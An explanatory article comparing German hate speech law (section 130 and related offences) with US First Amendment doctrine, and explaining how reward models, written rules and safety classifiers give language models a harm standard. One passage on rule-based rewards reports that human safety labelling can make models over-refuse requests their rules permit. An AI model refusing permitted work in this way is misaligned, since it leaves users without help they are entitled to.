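# Hate speech law and the training of language models: one standard or many?

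## How does a language model come to have a standard of hateful speech?

Hate speech is, roughly, speech that attacks or demeans people because of a trait they share, such as race, religion or sexual orientation. It has no agreed definition, and legal definitions vary by country. Germany, India, Canada and many other democracies punish some of it, while the United States protects most of it under the First Amendment.

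A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece (a "token") at a time, predicting each piece from those before it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies offer chatbots built on such models, and people in nearly every country use them. Some users ask for a joke about an ethnic minority, or for a speech demanding that minority's expulsion. The chatbot may write it, decline, or write something milder. The rule that determines the response, whether written down or learned in training, is the model's harm standard. This standard, which no legislature enacted, comes from a series of training steps, and people make judgements about hate at several of them.

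### How training produces the standard

The first step is pretraining, in which the developer trains the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting "base model" can continue a text but has no settled way of answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida and scraps of encyclopedia boilerplate. A base model hardly has a harm standard, because internet text contains both racist posts and condemnations of them, and the model can continue either.

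Developers next train the model on example conversations until it reliably answers as an assistant would. They then collect preference data, records of which of two answers a person or a model judged better. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the method that later work treats as standard in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. To build InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, they hired about 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers to about 13,000 training prompts and ranked the model's answers to about 33,000.

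Forty people cannot score every answer that a model tries out during training, so developers train a second model to predict their judgements. This is the reward model. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score r. The standard way to fit it is the Bradley-Terry formula, an older statistical model of paired comparisons:

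P(answer A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a user asks for a joke about a religious minority. The reward model gives a score of 2.0 to answer A, a mild joke about holiday cooking, and 0.5 to answer B, a joke built on a slur. The sigmoid of the difference, 1.5, is about 0.82, so the model predicts an 82% chance that an annotator will choose A. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. It is 0.20 if the annotator picked A and 1.70 if the annotator picked B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average penalty, so if annotators regularly picked B, it would eventually score higher than A.

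Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give 82 percent. A reward model therefore ranks answers, and no point on its scale marks where speech becomes unlawful, or even hateful. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons rather than an absolute measuring device, and says that who supplies the labels determines which distinctions it can learn. If no annotator ranks an insult to someone's caste below ordinary rudeness, those comparisons won't teach the reward model to do so.

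The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model repeatedly generates answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this step, without human labels. A contractor's verdict on one pair of jokes thus affects answers to requests that no contractor saw. The method is meant to generalise in this way, but the reward model is an imperfect proxy for human judgement, and optimising hard against it exaggerates its errors. Lambert describes the usual restraint, a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

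Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than with "human values" in any broader sense. In a preliminary check, labellers who had supplied no training data liked the results about as much as those who had. The check did not cover broader groups of users or requests on which people disagree about the right behaviour, and such disagreements are common with hateful speech.

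A variant, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 as Constitutional AI, replaces many of the human judgements with a model's. A constitution, or model specification, is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave, used in training. As Lambert explains, a model first criticises and revises its own answers against one principle after another, and the developer trains on the revised answers. A model then receives two answers together with a principle and picks the one that fits better. Those picks become preference data, and the reward model and reinforcement learning follow as before. Lambert puts the cost of a human preference judgement at a dollar or more and a model's at under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but not very biased, while model-made data are less noisy but more biased. Forty annotators will disagree about a borderline joke, whereas one judging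 model will tend to return the same verdict each time, and any slant in that verdict goes into all the labels.

The 2022 method is now one part of a longer process. Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on preference data, and a growing share of training uses tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. There is no comparable way to check whether a paragraph is hateful, so models still learn to judge that from preferences and written rules.

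### Where judgements about hate enter

A standard of hateful speech first enters a language model through the instructions given to annotators. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a paper that shares its main title with Lambert's book, reproduces items from the instructions for InstructGPT. Labellers had to mark, among other things, whether a user "asks for content denigrating a protected class". A protected class, or protected group, is one that a law or policy shields from hateful speech, and an annotator without a list of such groups has to guess which ones count. Futurism reported that the magazine *Inc.* had uncovered longer guidelines from Surge AI, a company whose contractors help train commercial chatbots, including Anthropic's Claude. Those guidelines, last updated in July 2024, covered hate speech alongside violence and medical advice.

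When the instructions don't cover a case, annotators rely on what they know. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which annotators ranked answers to users who had mentioned self-harm. Some favoured answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users elsewhere. Annotators' national sense of which insults are grave could affect a model's training in the same way, though Mu and colleagues did not test for that.

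A model can also get its standard from the developer's written rules. Anthropic's current version is *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in which the company generally prefers cultivating judgement to setting strict rules. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that the company uses the text directly in training, including to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a target for training and evaluation that the company's production models do not yet fully meet.

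Mu and colleagues show how a written rule can turn into a number. They began with two documents. The content policy defined which requests count as unsafe, with hate speech as one of four areas. The behaviour policy said how to respond: refuse briefly, refuse with some care, or comply. The two come apart in practice, since a request to write fresh racial abuse and a request to classify an abusive post both concern hate, and a sensible policy can refuse the one and grant the other. The team broke these policies into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". A grading model estimated the probability that each statement was true, and a weighted sum of the estimates went on top of the reward model's score:

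total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is a feature computed from those estimates and each w is its weight. On a measure combining safety with usefulness, the method scored 97.1, against 91.7 for a model trained on human safety labels. A model trained for helpfulness alone scored 95.8, so adding the human labels lowered the score. Human labelling can make a model too cautious, which leads to over-refusal, meaning that the model declines requests the applicable rule permits. The method needs an accurate grader, however. The largest grader judged 93.6 percent of the statements correctly and the smallest 43.8 percent. The method also doesn't address the hard part, which is agreeing on what counts as hate speech. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already deliberated and agreed on a content policy.

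A safety classifier is a separate model that reads a request or an answer and labels it safe or unsafe. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, name Llama Guard and ShieldGemma as examples. Such a classifier works from a list of categories, each described in ordinary language. Companies can run one beside a deployed chatbot to block text. They can also be used in training. Mu and colleagues used one to find and label the requests on which their model would be trained to behave safely. If the classifier misses a form of abuse, requests involving it may never enter that training set.

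The final opportunity to shape the model's standard comes at deployment, through the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company running a chatbot places before the user's conversation. The company can rewrite these instructions without retraining the model, but they cannot override every rule. Under OpenAI's scheme, some rules are defaults and others are fixed. A user who asks for a "roast" can set aside the default against abusive language, but neither users nor outside developers can set aside the fixed rules.

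### What a speech offence consists of

Legislatures set their standards differently. Their statutes vary in wording but build speech offences from a small set of elements. A man might, for example, write on a public page that members of a religious minority are vermin and that the town should drive them out.

- The act is what he did. Here he published words; other offences turn on threatening, insulting, inciting or displaying a symbol.
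- The protected group is the set of people the law shields. A statute that lists race but omits religion may not reach his post.
- The intent requirement is what he must have meant, known or risked. He may have wanted an expulsion, or merely have known that readers could take him at his word.
- The context is the setting: a history teacher who quotes the post in class has used the same words.
- The required effect is what the words must cause or be likely to cause, such as violence or public disorder. Some offences require none.
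- The reader is the person by whose understanding a court judges the words, often an ordinary, sensible one (the reasonable-person test).

Countries make different choices on each of these. A reward model receives little of this information, because its input is a prompt and an answer. That text contains the words and usually identifies the group they target, but it mostly leaves out the speaker's purpose, the audience and the aftermath. OpenAI concedes that the chatbot itself also rarely has information about a user's full situation, intent or later use of the text.

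### A legal line and a harm standard

Criminal law and a developer's harm standard also do different jobs, so there is no reason to expect them to cover the same speech. Criminal law sets out when the state may punish a person, and a court applies it after the event, to evidence that the accused can contest. A harm standard determines what the developer's product will write, and it is applied in seconds, before anyone has published anything. A mistaken refusal leaves the user without an answer, whereas a mistaken conviction can deprive a defendant of their liberty.

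A developer may refuse to produce lawful text because its customers dislike it or because it would embarrass the company. It may also allow text that some countries' laws prohibit. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* carried an August 2025 Reuters review of the internal rules that Meta's staff and contractors followed when building and training its chatbots. The rules banned hate speech but made an exception for statements demeaning people on the basis of protected characteristics, under which a paragraph arguing that Black people are "dumber than white people" was acceptable. Meta was using its own definition of hate speech, and whether a given country could punish someone for publishing the paragraph depends on the parts listed above. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford legal scholar whom Reuters consulted, distinguished a platform that lets a user post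 such material from one that produces it, and said the legal questions were not yet settled.

Law influences the harm standard indirectly. Askell and colleagues say that Anthropic's more specific guidelines can reflect legal, commercial and reputational constraints. OpenAI says its hard rules forbid, among other things, behaviour that could "violate laws", but does not say there whose laws it means.

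That omission matters because a company typically trains one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and deployment holds fixed, and serves users everywhere from it. By January 2024 users in 193 countries could send OpenAI feedback on its chatbot's answers, according to the 2024 paper that reproduced the InstructGPT sheet. Jiang and colleagues point out that an ordinary reward model is also fixed, so when a new hate speech regulation arrives, the developer has to collect new annotations, retrain the reward model and run the reinforcement learning again. The same request typed in Berlin, Chicago and Delhi can go to the same weights, even though each user is in a different jurisdiction, a territory with its own law and courts. Those weights already contain whatever the annotators and rule-writers decided about hate.

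## What hateful speech does German law punish?

Germany's main hate speech provision is section 130 of its Criminal Code, *Volksverhetzung*, usually translated as incitement to hatred. It contains several offences, added by parliament at different times, that differ in whom they protect and what a prosecutor must prove. Other sections deal with banned symbols (86a), religious beliefs (166) and hateful insults (192a).

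| Provision | What the speaker does | Who or what it protects | Link to public peace | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130(1) | Incites hatred, calls for violent or arbitrary measures, or attacks human dignity | National, racial, religious and ethnic groups, "sections of the population", and their members | Words suited to disturbing it | 5 years (minimum 3 months) |
| 130(2) | Spreads such content, or makes or stocks it in order to spread it | As in (1) | None | 3 years |
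| 130(3) | Publicly approves of, denies or downplays Nazi genocide | Public peace | Words suited to disturbing it | 5 years |
| 130(4) | Publicly approves of, glorifies or justifies Nazi tyranny | Public peace and the dignity of the victims | Actual disturbance | 3 years |
| 130(5) | Publicly approves of, denies or grossly trivialises genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes | As in (1) | Words suited to disturbing it and to inciting hatred or violence | 3 years |
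| 86a | Uses symbols of Nazi or banned organisations | The constitutional order | None | 3 years |
| 166 | Reviles a creed, or a church or similar body | Religious and philosophical beliefs | Words suited to disturbing it | 3 years |
| 192a | Sends demeaning content, unasked, to a member of the group it demeans | A fixed list of groups | None | 2 years |

A court can impose a fine instead of prison for any of these except 130(1).

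### Attacks on groups

In the official translation, Gesetze im Internet's *German Criminal Code*, paragraph (1) has two parts. The first covers inciting hatred against a group or calling for "violent or arbitrary measures" against it. The second covers violating people's human dignity by insulting, maliciously maligning or defaming them as members of a group. Someone who posts that a religious minority are vermin and that the town should drive them out risks conviction under both.

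To find an attack on a group's dignity, Germany's highest criminal court, the BGH (2018), looks for something close to a denial of people's right to live in the German community. Ordinary rudeness about the group is not enough. Once a court has found an attack on dignity, it does not weigh the speaker's freedom of expression against it.

The phrase "sections of the population" makes the list of protected groups open-ended. Courts apply it to any sizeable part of the population distinguishable by a shared political, social, occupational or other trait. A bill before the Bundestag (2018), the federal parliament, listed workers, farmers, communists, dark-skinned people, foreigners and refugees as groups that the courts had accepted. The right-wing party Alternative for Germany (AfD), which introduced the bill, objected that courts had denied Germans as such the same protection because they did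 not consider Germans a clearly defined target. Paragraph (1) names neither sex nor sexual orientation, so people attacked on those grounds also depend on the open phrase. In 2020 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne held that the phrase covers women.

Paragraph (1) originally mentioned only sections of the population. As BUG's *Revising section 130 of the Criminal Code* explains, an EU Framework Decision required member states to protect individual members of groups too, and Germany changed the wording to comply.

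All these offences require intent, because section 15 of the Code makes only intentional conduct criminal unless a statute expressly covers negligence. In German doctrine, a person usually acts intentionally if they recognise that a result is possible and accept it, so a speaker need not aim to cause hatred. Some of the wording requires more. "Maliciously" implies a bad motive, commentators often read "incites" as requiring a purpose, and someone who stocks leaflets commits an offence under paragraph (2) only if they mean to spread them or help another person do so.

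Paragraph (2) omits the reference to public peace. A person who disseminates content that incites hatred against a protected group can therefore be guilty without a separate finding about its likely effect on the public. Attempts are also punishable.

### Nazi crimes, other atrocities and banned symbols

Paragraph (3) applies to statements about genocide committed by the Nazi regime, and paragraph (4) applies to praise for the regime's tyrannical rule.

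Parliament added paragraph (5) in October 2022 to cover other atrocities. The broadcaster DW gave Rwanda, the genocide of the Yazidis and China's treatment of the Uyghurs as examples of crimes that people deny or play down. The new offence is narrower than paragraph (3) because trivialisation has to be "gross" and the statement must be suited both to inciting hatred or violence against a group or its members and to disturbing the public peace. Merely getting the history of a distant war wrong does not meet that test.

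Section 86a bans the public use of symbols of Nazi organisations and of outlawed parties and associations. The version reprinted by the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) lists flags, badges, parts of uniforms, slogans and forms of greeting, along with anything confusingly similar. "Everything for Germany", a slogan of the Nazi stormtroopers, consists of ordinary words, so a filter that looked for slurs would miss it. The offence does not require sympathy with the Nazis, but the BGH held in 2007 that it does not cover a crossed-out swastika that plainly expresses opposition.

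Section 86(4) exempts teaching, research, art, civic education, reporting on current or historical events, and similar purposes. The exemption applies to banned symbols and to section 130(2) to (5), so a history teacher can show a swastika flag or hand out extracts from a denialist pamphlet. It does not apply to section 130(1), so a teacher who reads the vermin post aloud in class relies instead on the point that quoting incitement to explain it is not inciting.

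### Hateful insults and religious beliefs

Parliament created section 192a in 2021 to close a gap. Someone who posted a sealed letter full of antisemitic abuse to a Jewish organisation might not be punishable under section 130, because the letter was not public, or for the ordinary offence of insult, because it did not single out the recipient. Section 192a punishes sending such content unsolicited to a member of the group it demeans, if the content is suited to attacking human dignity. Unlike section 130, it has a closed list of traits: national, racial, religious or ethnic origin, philosophical belief, disability and sexual orientation.

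Section 166 protects beliefs as well as believers, but only against abuse severe enough to threaten public peace. It punishes reviling the content of a religious or philosophical creed, or a church or similar association in Germany, its institutions or its customs. Theological criticism and most mockery remain lawful. Calling a doctrine absurd may raise a question under section 166 without inciting hatred of the people who hold it.

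### How a court must read the words

The Federal Constitutional Court can strike down statutes and reverse convictions that violate the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. Its main rule on interpretation comes from *Soldiers-murderers* (1995), which decided four cases about insulting the army. During NATO manoeuvres, one complainant had hung up a blanket at a crossroads bearing the English words "A SOLDIER IS A MURDER". The others had used a leaflet, a letter to a newspaper and a banner to call soldiers murderers or potential murderers. The Constitutional Court reversed all four convictions because the criminal courts had not properly established what the statements meant.

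A court must interpret a statement as an "unprejudiced and sensible public" would understand it. Neither the speaker's private intention nor the target's reaction decides its meaning. The court starts from the wording, then considers the surrounding text and any circumstances the audience could have known about. If a statement can bear several meanings, the court may convict on the punishable one only after excluding the others on conclusive grounds. It can ignore far-fetched readings that neither the words nor the circumstances support. This is a version of the reasonable-person test with an added safeguard for the speaker. It establishes only what the statement means, so the prosecutor still has to prove intent.

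The added step mattered in the leaflet case. The trial court had taken "murderer" to mean a person who kills from a reprehensible state of mind. But people also use the word loosely for anyone who kills, and the text that followed in the leaflet was about killing, militarism and refusing military service. The leaflet also used the words "world wide", which suggested that its target was soldiering in general and not the German army. The judges reasoned that the larger the group, the less a remark about it affects any one member's honour. They added that the main point of a statement about a large group may still be to defame people, especially if the speaker infers the group's inferiority from ethnic, racial, physical or intellectual traits.

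Three of the four reversals came by a vote of five to three. Judge Haas dissented, arguing that the ordinary courts are responsible for interpreting statements and had done so correctly. The criminal courts had to decide the cases again, since the majority had neither acquitted anyone nor declared the slogan lawful.

The same rule applies to hate speech offences. In *Soldaten sind Mörder* (1994), a panel of the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) had already set aside a conviction for incitement and insult over a car sticker with the soldiers slogan, because the lower court had read it one-sidedly. Two later cases show how context can change the result. According to *Federal Constitutional Court Reverses the Hatespeech Conviction of Journalist*, the judges relied heavily on the soldiers decision when they reversed a conviction over a headline about a local political candidate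 that included the words "a Jew". But the court upheld the conviction of a former leader of the far-right party Die Rechte, who had called the chair of a Jewish community an insolent "Jew functionary" and urged a boycott of Jewish organisations online. The judges considered German history when deciding how an audience would understand the term. Courts give reasons for rejecting an innocent reading, which a reward model's output does not include.

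### Why a law may single out the Nazis

Human dignity is the first part of the German rationale. The Basic Law opens by declaring dignity inviolable, and in the soldiers decision the court called it the root of all the basic rights and held that no single right can outweigh it. Freedom of opinion therefore always yields to dignity, though a court needs careful reasons before it finds that speech has violated it.

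The second part concerns the Nazi past, and it raises a constitutional difficulty because only "general laws" may restrict opinions in Germany. A general law protects some interest, such as honour or safety, against anyone who threatens it, whatever their politics. Section 86a counts as a general law because it applies to the symbols of any banned organisation. Section 130(4) does not, because it punishes praise for the Nazi regime but not for other regimes, such as Stalin's.

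A lawyer who organised rallies in memory of Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, made that objection after the authorities banned the 2005 rally in Wunsiedel, where Hess was buried. In the Wunsiedel decision, the Federal Constitutional Court (2009) agreed that paragraph (4) was not a general law but upheld it. The judges described the Basic Law as largely a rejection of the Nazi regime. They reasoned that endorsing that regime in Germany attacks the community's identity and can threaten peace in a way that other opinions do not. They therefore recognised a single exception to the general-law requirement, for laws against propaganda that endorses Nazi rule as it existed from 1933 to 1945, and held that it could not be transferred to other conflicts. A developer that put paragraph (4) into a worldwide harm standard would be applying to every country a rule that the court justified by German history.

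The exception is also narrow. The judges said the Basic Law contains no general principle against Nazi ideas, so a person can spread Nazi ideology, or a false account of the period, without breaking the law. Paragraph (4) applies when someone endorses the regime's atrocities, even by implication. Unreserved praise for Hess counted as endorsement because he stood for the regime as a whole, but praise for a leading Nazi purely as an individual would not.

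The court also read "public peace" narrowly, to mean that public life stays peaceful. Speech endangers it by calling for lawbreaking, stirring up aggression, lowering people's inhibitions against violence or intimidating those it targets. Public peace does not include freedom from upsetting ideas, and preventing a "poisoning of the intellectual atmosphere" does not justify punishment.

### Denial and trivialisation

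Two rulings of 22 June 2018 applied this to statements about the Holocaust. Criminal courts had sentenced Ursula Haverbeck to two years in prison for publishing articles that denied there was mass gassing at Auschwitz. The Federal Constitutional Court (2018) refused to take up her complaint. Freedom of opinion protects even unsound opinions, but not factual claims that are deliberately or demonstrably false. The conviction was constitutional even insofar as the articles contained opinions. The judges held that, given German history, denying the genocide legitimises it and can serve as a code for stirring up hostility towards Jews. Courts may therefore generally presume that denial endangers public peace, unless unusual circumstances rule this out. Haverbeck's articles illustrated the danger, since in them she demanded that Jewish leaders correct the record and warned of "the doom of the Jewry".

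In the companion case, a man had posted a recording on his website and YouTube channel. The speaker in it attacked an exhibition about the German army's wartime crimes, accused Holocaust survivors of profiting from lectures and claimed that people had followed the SS into the camps voluntarily. A regional court fined the man 3,000 euros for trivialising Nazi crimes, but the Federal Constitutional Court (2018) reversed the conviction. The regional court had described the recording as a one-sided whitewash which insinuated that fewer people were murdered than historians say, but it had not found denial, approval or incitement to aggression. A court cannot presume that trivialisation endangers the public peace and has to establish the danger separately. An annotator with a single category for "Holocaust denial and distortion" would probably have given the texts in both cases the same label.

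Speakers outside Germany can also commit the offence. *Federal Court of Justice (BGH) Convicts Foreigner for Internet Posted Incitement* (2001) describes a ruling that applied section 130 to Holocaust denial published online from abroad.

### Criticism and proposals for change

The most persistent criticism is that "public peace" is too vague for a criminal statute. The judges in Wunsiedel conceded much of this. They wrote that if the phrase alone made speech criminal, it would be hard to reconcile with the constitutional requirement that people can tell in advance what is forbidden. But they replied that the other elements, such as glorifying Nazi tyranny, already define the offence, so the reference to public peace only filters out untypical cases. That answer is convincing for glorification and denial but weaker for trivialisation, where, under the 2018 ruling, guilt depends on the separate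 finding about public peace.

Others complain that the section covers too little. In *Antisemitische Volksverhetzung*, Hoven and Witting (2024) studied how the authorities handle incitement cases, found considerable problems in prosecuting antisemitic agitation, and proposed rewriting paragraphs (1) and (2).

A different objection to the 2022 paragraph was that parliament had scandalously expanded the criminal law despite the government's promise of restraint. Kubiciel (2022) replied in *Welcher Skandal?* that the change was largely symbolic. An article on Verfassungsblog (2022) linked the new offence to a Bundestag resolution on the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine, and to the concern that legislatures should not take over the courts' task of deciding what counts as genocide. The offence partly addresses this concern by requiring that a statement be suited to inciting hatred or violence,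 so disagreeing with parliament about history is not enough for a conviction.

On 30 September 2026 the federal cabinet approved a bill to make the law stricter by letting courts bar people convicted of *Volksverhetzung* from standing for election. The bar would require a prison sentence of at least a year, and the plan would also keep such people out of the permanent civil service (Rath, 2026, *Strafrechtsverschärfung*). They could still vote (Nichau, 2026, *Umstritten*). Judges could impose the election bar for two to five years but would not have to, according to Faktenfackel's *NIUS-Kommentar zum Wahlrechtsentzug bei Volksverhetzung*, a fact-check of a commentary that drew on criticism from the German Bar Association. The AfD, by contrast, has proposed a bill to abolish the courts' power to take away electoral rights (Bundestag, 2026, *AfD will richterliche Aberkennung des Wahlrechts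 abschaffen*).

The state government of Hesse was still pressing in October 2026 to criminalise denial of Israel's right to exist in certain circumstances, and was relying on a legal opinion to overcome constitutional doubts, according to n-tv's *Neuer Vorstoß* (2026). The Wunsiedel decision is a serious obstacle to such a law. Hesse would have to show that the offence is a general law, neutral between political views, or persuade the court to extend an exception that it confined to the endorsement of Nazi rule.

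## Why does United States law protect most hateful speech?

The United States has no general hate speech offence. The First Amendment forbids the government from abridging "the freedom of speech", and the Supreme Court recognises no exception for speech merely because it is hateful. The government can punish hateful words only if they fall into one of a few narrow categories, chiefly incitement, true threats and fighting words, which apply to speech on any subject. A man who posts that a religious minority are vermin and that the town should drive them out has almost certainly committed no crime in the United States, though he would risk prison in Germany.

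### Incitement, threats and fighting words

The incitement test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader had invited a television reporter to a rally where hooded figures, some armed, burned a cross. On film, he warned that there might have to be "some revengeance taken" if the President, Congress and the Supreme Court continued to suppress white people. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence as a means of political reform and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the Ohio statute punished mere advocacy. A state may punish a call for force or lawbreaking only if the speaker's words are "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and likely to produce it.

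The prosecutor therefore has to prove intent, imminence and likelihood. Intent means that the speaker wanted the lawless action or knew that it would follow, so failing to foresee a riot is not enough. Most prosecutions over written words fail on imminence. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), police were clearing a street of anti-war protesters when one of them said that they would take the street back later. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because he had at most urged lawbreaking at some indefinite time. Likelihood depends on the audience, since an angry crowd is more likely than amused passers-by to act on a call to riot. A prosecution over the vermin post would fail at least on imminence, because people read the post at home at different times and it contains no call to act now. The man might be guilty if he shouted the same words to an armed crowd outside the minority's place of worship.

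A threat can be punished even if there is no crowd and the violence is not imminent. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Virginia v. Black* (2003) defined true threats as statements by which a speaker means to communicate a serious intention to commit unlawful violence against a particular person or group. The speaker need not plan to carry out the threat, because the fear it causes is also a harm. The case involved two cross burnings. Barry Black had led a Klan rally where the group burned a cross in a private field with the owner's permission. Richard Elliott and Jonathan O'Mara had driven onto the property of Elliott's African American neighbour and set a cross alight about 20 feet from the neighbour's house. The neighbour had complained about gunfire from Elliott's back garden.

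The Court held that Virginia could ban cross burning done with intent to intimidate. It still overturned Black's conviction, because the trial judge had told the jury that it could infer this intent from the burning alone. Four justices wrote that a burning cross may be a threat or may be political expression, and that the First Amendment does not allow a conviction that ignores the context. In Germany, by contrast, section 86a generally makes it an offence to display a swastika in public, whether or not the display frightens anyone.

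*Virginia v. Black* left courts divided over what a speaker must know about the effect of their words. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court settled on recklessness. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, including "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you." Colorado's courts asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The majority ruled that the state also had to prove that Counterman consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threatening violence. Justice Kagan reasoned that without this requirement, people unsure how a court might read their words would avoid lawful speech too. Courts can still use the reasonable-person test to help identify a threat, but it is no longer enough for a conviction. Recklessness is close to the lowest form of intent in German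 law, and it is easier to prove than the purpose or knowledge that incitement requires.

Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result, would have left open whether recklessness is enough in every threat case. She warned that juries judge angry exaggeration by norms of language that differ between communities, and that outsiders are more likely to misread members of religious and cultural minorities. Annotators who label text for a reward model could make the same mistake, without the speaker there to explain what the words meant.

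Fighting words are face-to-face insults likely to provoke an ordinary person to immediate violence. The Supreme Court created the category in *Chaplinsky v. New Hampshire* (1942) and has not upheld a conviction under it since. An online post can hardly qualify, because the speaker and the target are not in the same place. Other laws apply to hateful words when they are part of another wrong, such as stalking, workplace harassment or the defamation of a named person.

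### Why a law may not single out hateful views

Legislatures cannot get round these limits by writing a narrow law against the worst racist speech, because government may not favour one side of an argument over another. This rule, called viewpoint neutrality, applies even within the categories of speech that government may punish.

In 1990 several teenagers allegedly taped together broken chair legs to make a cross and burned it inside the fenced yard of a Black family in St. Paul, Minnesota. The city could have charged them with arson or trespass, but the charges against one of them included violating an ordinance against displays, such as burning crosses and swastikas, that arouse anger or alarm "on the basis of race, color, creed, religion or gender". Minnesota's highest court had interpreted the ordinance to cover only fighting words, but in *R.A.V. v. St Paul* (1992) all nine justices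 of the U.S. Supreme Court voted to strike it down.

Justice Scalia, writing for five justices, accepted that a city may ban fighting words. But St. Paul had banned them only on listed subjects, so a person could still use equally vicious insults about someone's politics, union membership or homosexuality. Scalia wrote that the ordinance also took sides in practice. For example, a sign calling all "anti-Catholic bigots" misbegotten would be lawful, but a sign saying the same of "papists" would not. The city, he wrote, could not "license one side of a debate to fight freestyle" and hold the other to boxing rules. Justice White, who would have struck the ordinance down because it also covered protected speech, found this reasoning inconsistent. He argued that if government may ban a whole category of speech as worthless, it should be able to ban part of that category.

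Under the decision, a legislature may still ban only part of a punishable category of speech if it chooses that part for the same reason the whole category is punishable. Virginia could therefore ban intimidation by cross burning without banning every other form, because cross burning is especially frightening and the statute applied regardless of the victim's race or politics. The encyclopedia entry *R. A. V. v. City of St. Paul* notes that the Supreme Court narrowed the ruling a year later. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Court allowed a state to lengthen an attacker's sentence for choosing his victim by race, because the assault was already a crime and the state was punishing conduct.

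Most developers' rules on hate would fail this test if a city enacted them. OpenAI's labelling instructions for InstructGPT use the phrase "protected class", and a ban on denigrating such a class depends on a list of favoured groups, as the St. Paul ordinance did.

*Snyder v. Phelps* (2011) extended the protection to civil suits. Members of the Westboro Baptist Church picketed near the funeral of a Marine killed in Iraq, carrying signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers" and others abusing gay people. The Marine's father sued for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and a jury awarded him 10.9 million dollars, which the trial judge cut to about 5 million. A federal appeals court reversed the judgment, and the Supreme Court affirmed the reversal by eight votes to one. The picketers had stood on public land, followed police directions and addressed public issues, including homosexuality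 in the armed forces. The law they had allegedly broken was neutral on its face, but jurors applying it had to decide whether the speech was "outrageous", and the majority feared they would base that decision on their dislike of the message. Justice Alito dissented, describing the picketing as a vicious verbal assault on a private family when it was most vulnerable.

Alito wrote the lead opinion six years later in *Matal v. Tam* (2017). Simon Tam had named his Asian American rock band The Slants to reclaim a slur, and the trademark office refused to register the name under a statute barring marks that "disparage" people. The government argued that the statute was unbiased because it protected every group equally. All eight participating justices rejected that defence. A rule that lets people praise a group but not demean it still favours one view of the group, and Alito wrote that "giving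 offense is a viewpoint". In practice, such rules can also block members of the group that a slur insults, as this one blocked Tam.

An older precedent, *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952), allowed states to punish some hateful speech. The Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, the conviction of a white supremacist who had distributed leaflets in Chicago accusing Black people of rape, robbery and other crimes. The Illinois statute prohibited publications that portrayed "depravity, criminality, unchastity, or lack of virtue" in citizens of any race or religion. Justice Frankfurter treated this as group libel, reasoning that if a state may punish a false attack on one person's reputation, it may punish an attack on a group's. The Court has never overruled the decision and still occasionally cites it for the general point that defamation is punishable. But *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964)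 applied the First Amendment to libel law, and *Brandenburg* and *R.A.V.* undermined most of the remaining reasoning. When Illinois officials tried to keep neo-Nazis from marching in Skokie in the late 1970s, a federal appeals court declined to rely on *Beauharnais*. Courts would almost certainly strike down a new group libel law today.

### Censors, counterspeech and Waldron's objection

American judges have defended these rules mainly by pointing to how officials use the power to punish opinions. Justice Douglas, agreeing with the result in *Brandenburg*, recalled the First World War, when the government prosecuted people for pamphlets against conscription and the Supreme Court affirmed the conviction of the socialist leader Eugene Debs for a speech. Douglas wrote that the threats in such cases were "often loud but always puny". A state with the power to punish the Klan leader's warning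 in *Brandenburg* could also have punished the civil rights leader Charles Evers, who told Black residents of a Mississippi county that anyone breaking a boycott of white merchants would have their neck broken. The Supreme Court relied on the *Brandenburg* test to protect Evers in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982).

The other part of the defence is counterspeech. In a 1927 opinion, Justice Brandeis argued that where there is time to expose falsehoods through discussion, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence". This explains why imminence matters so much in the test, because when a mob is about to attack, there is no time for a reply.

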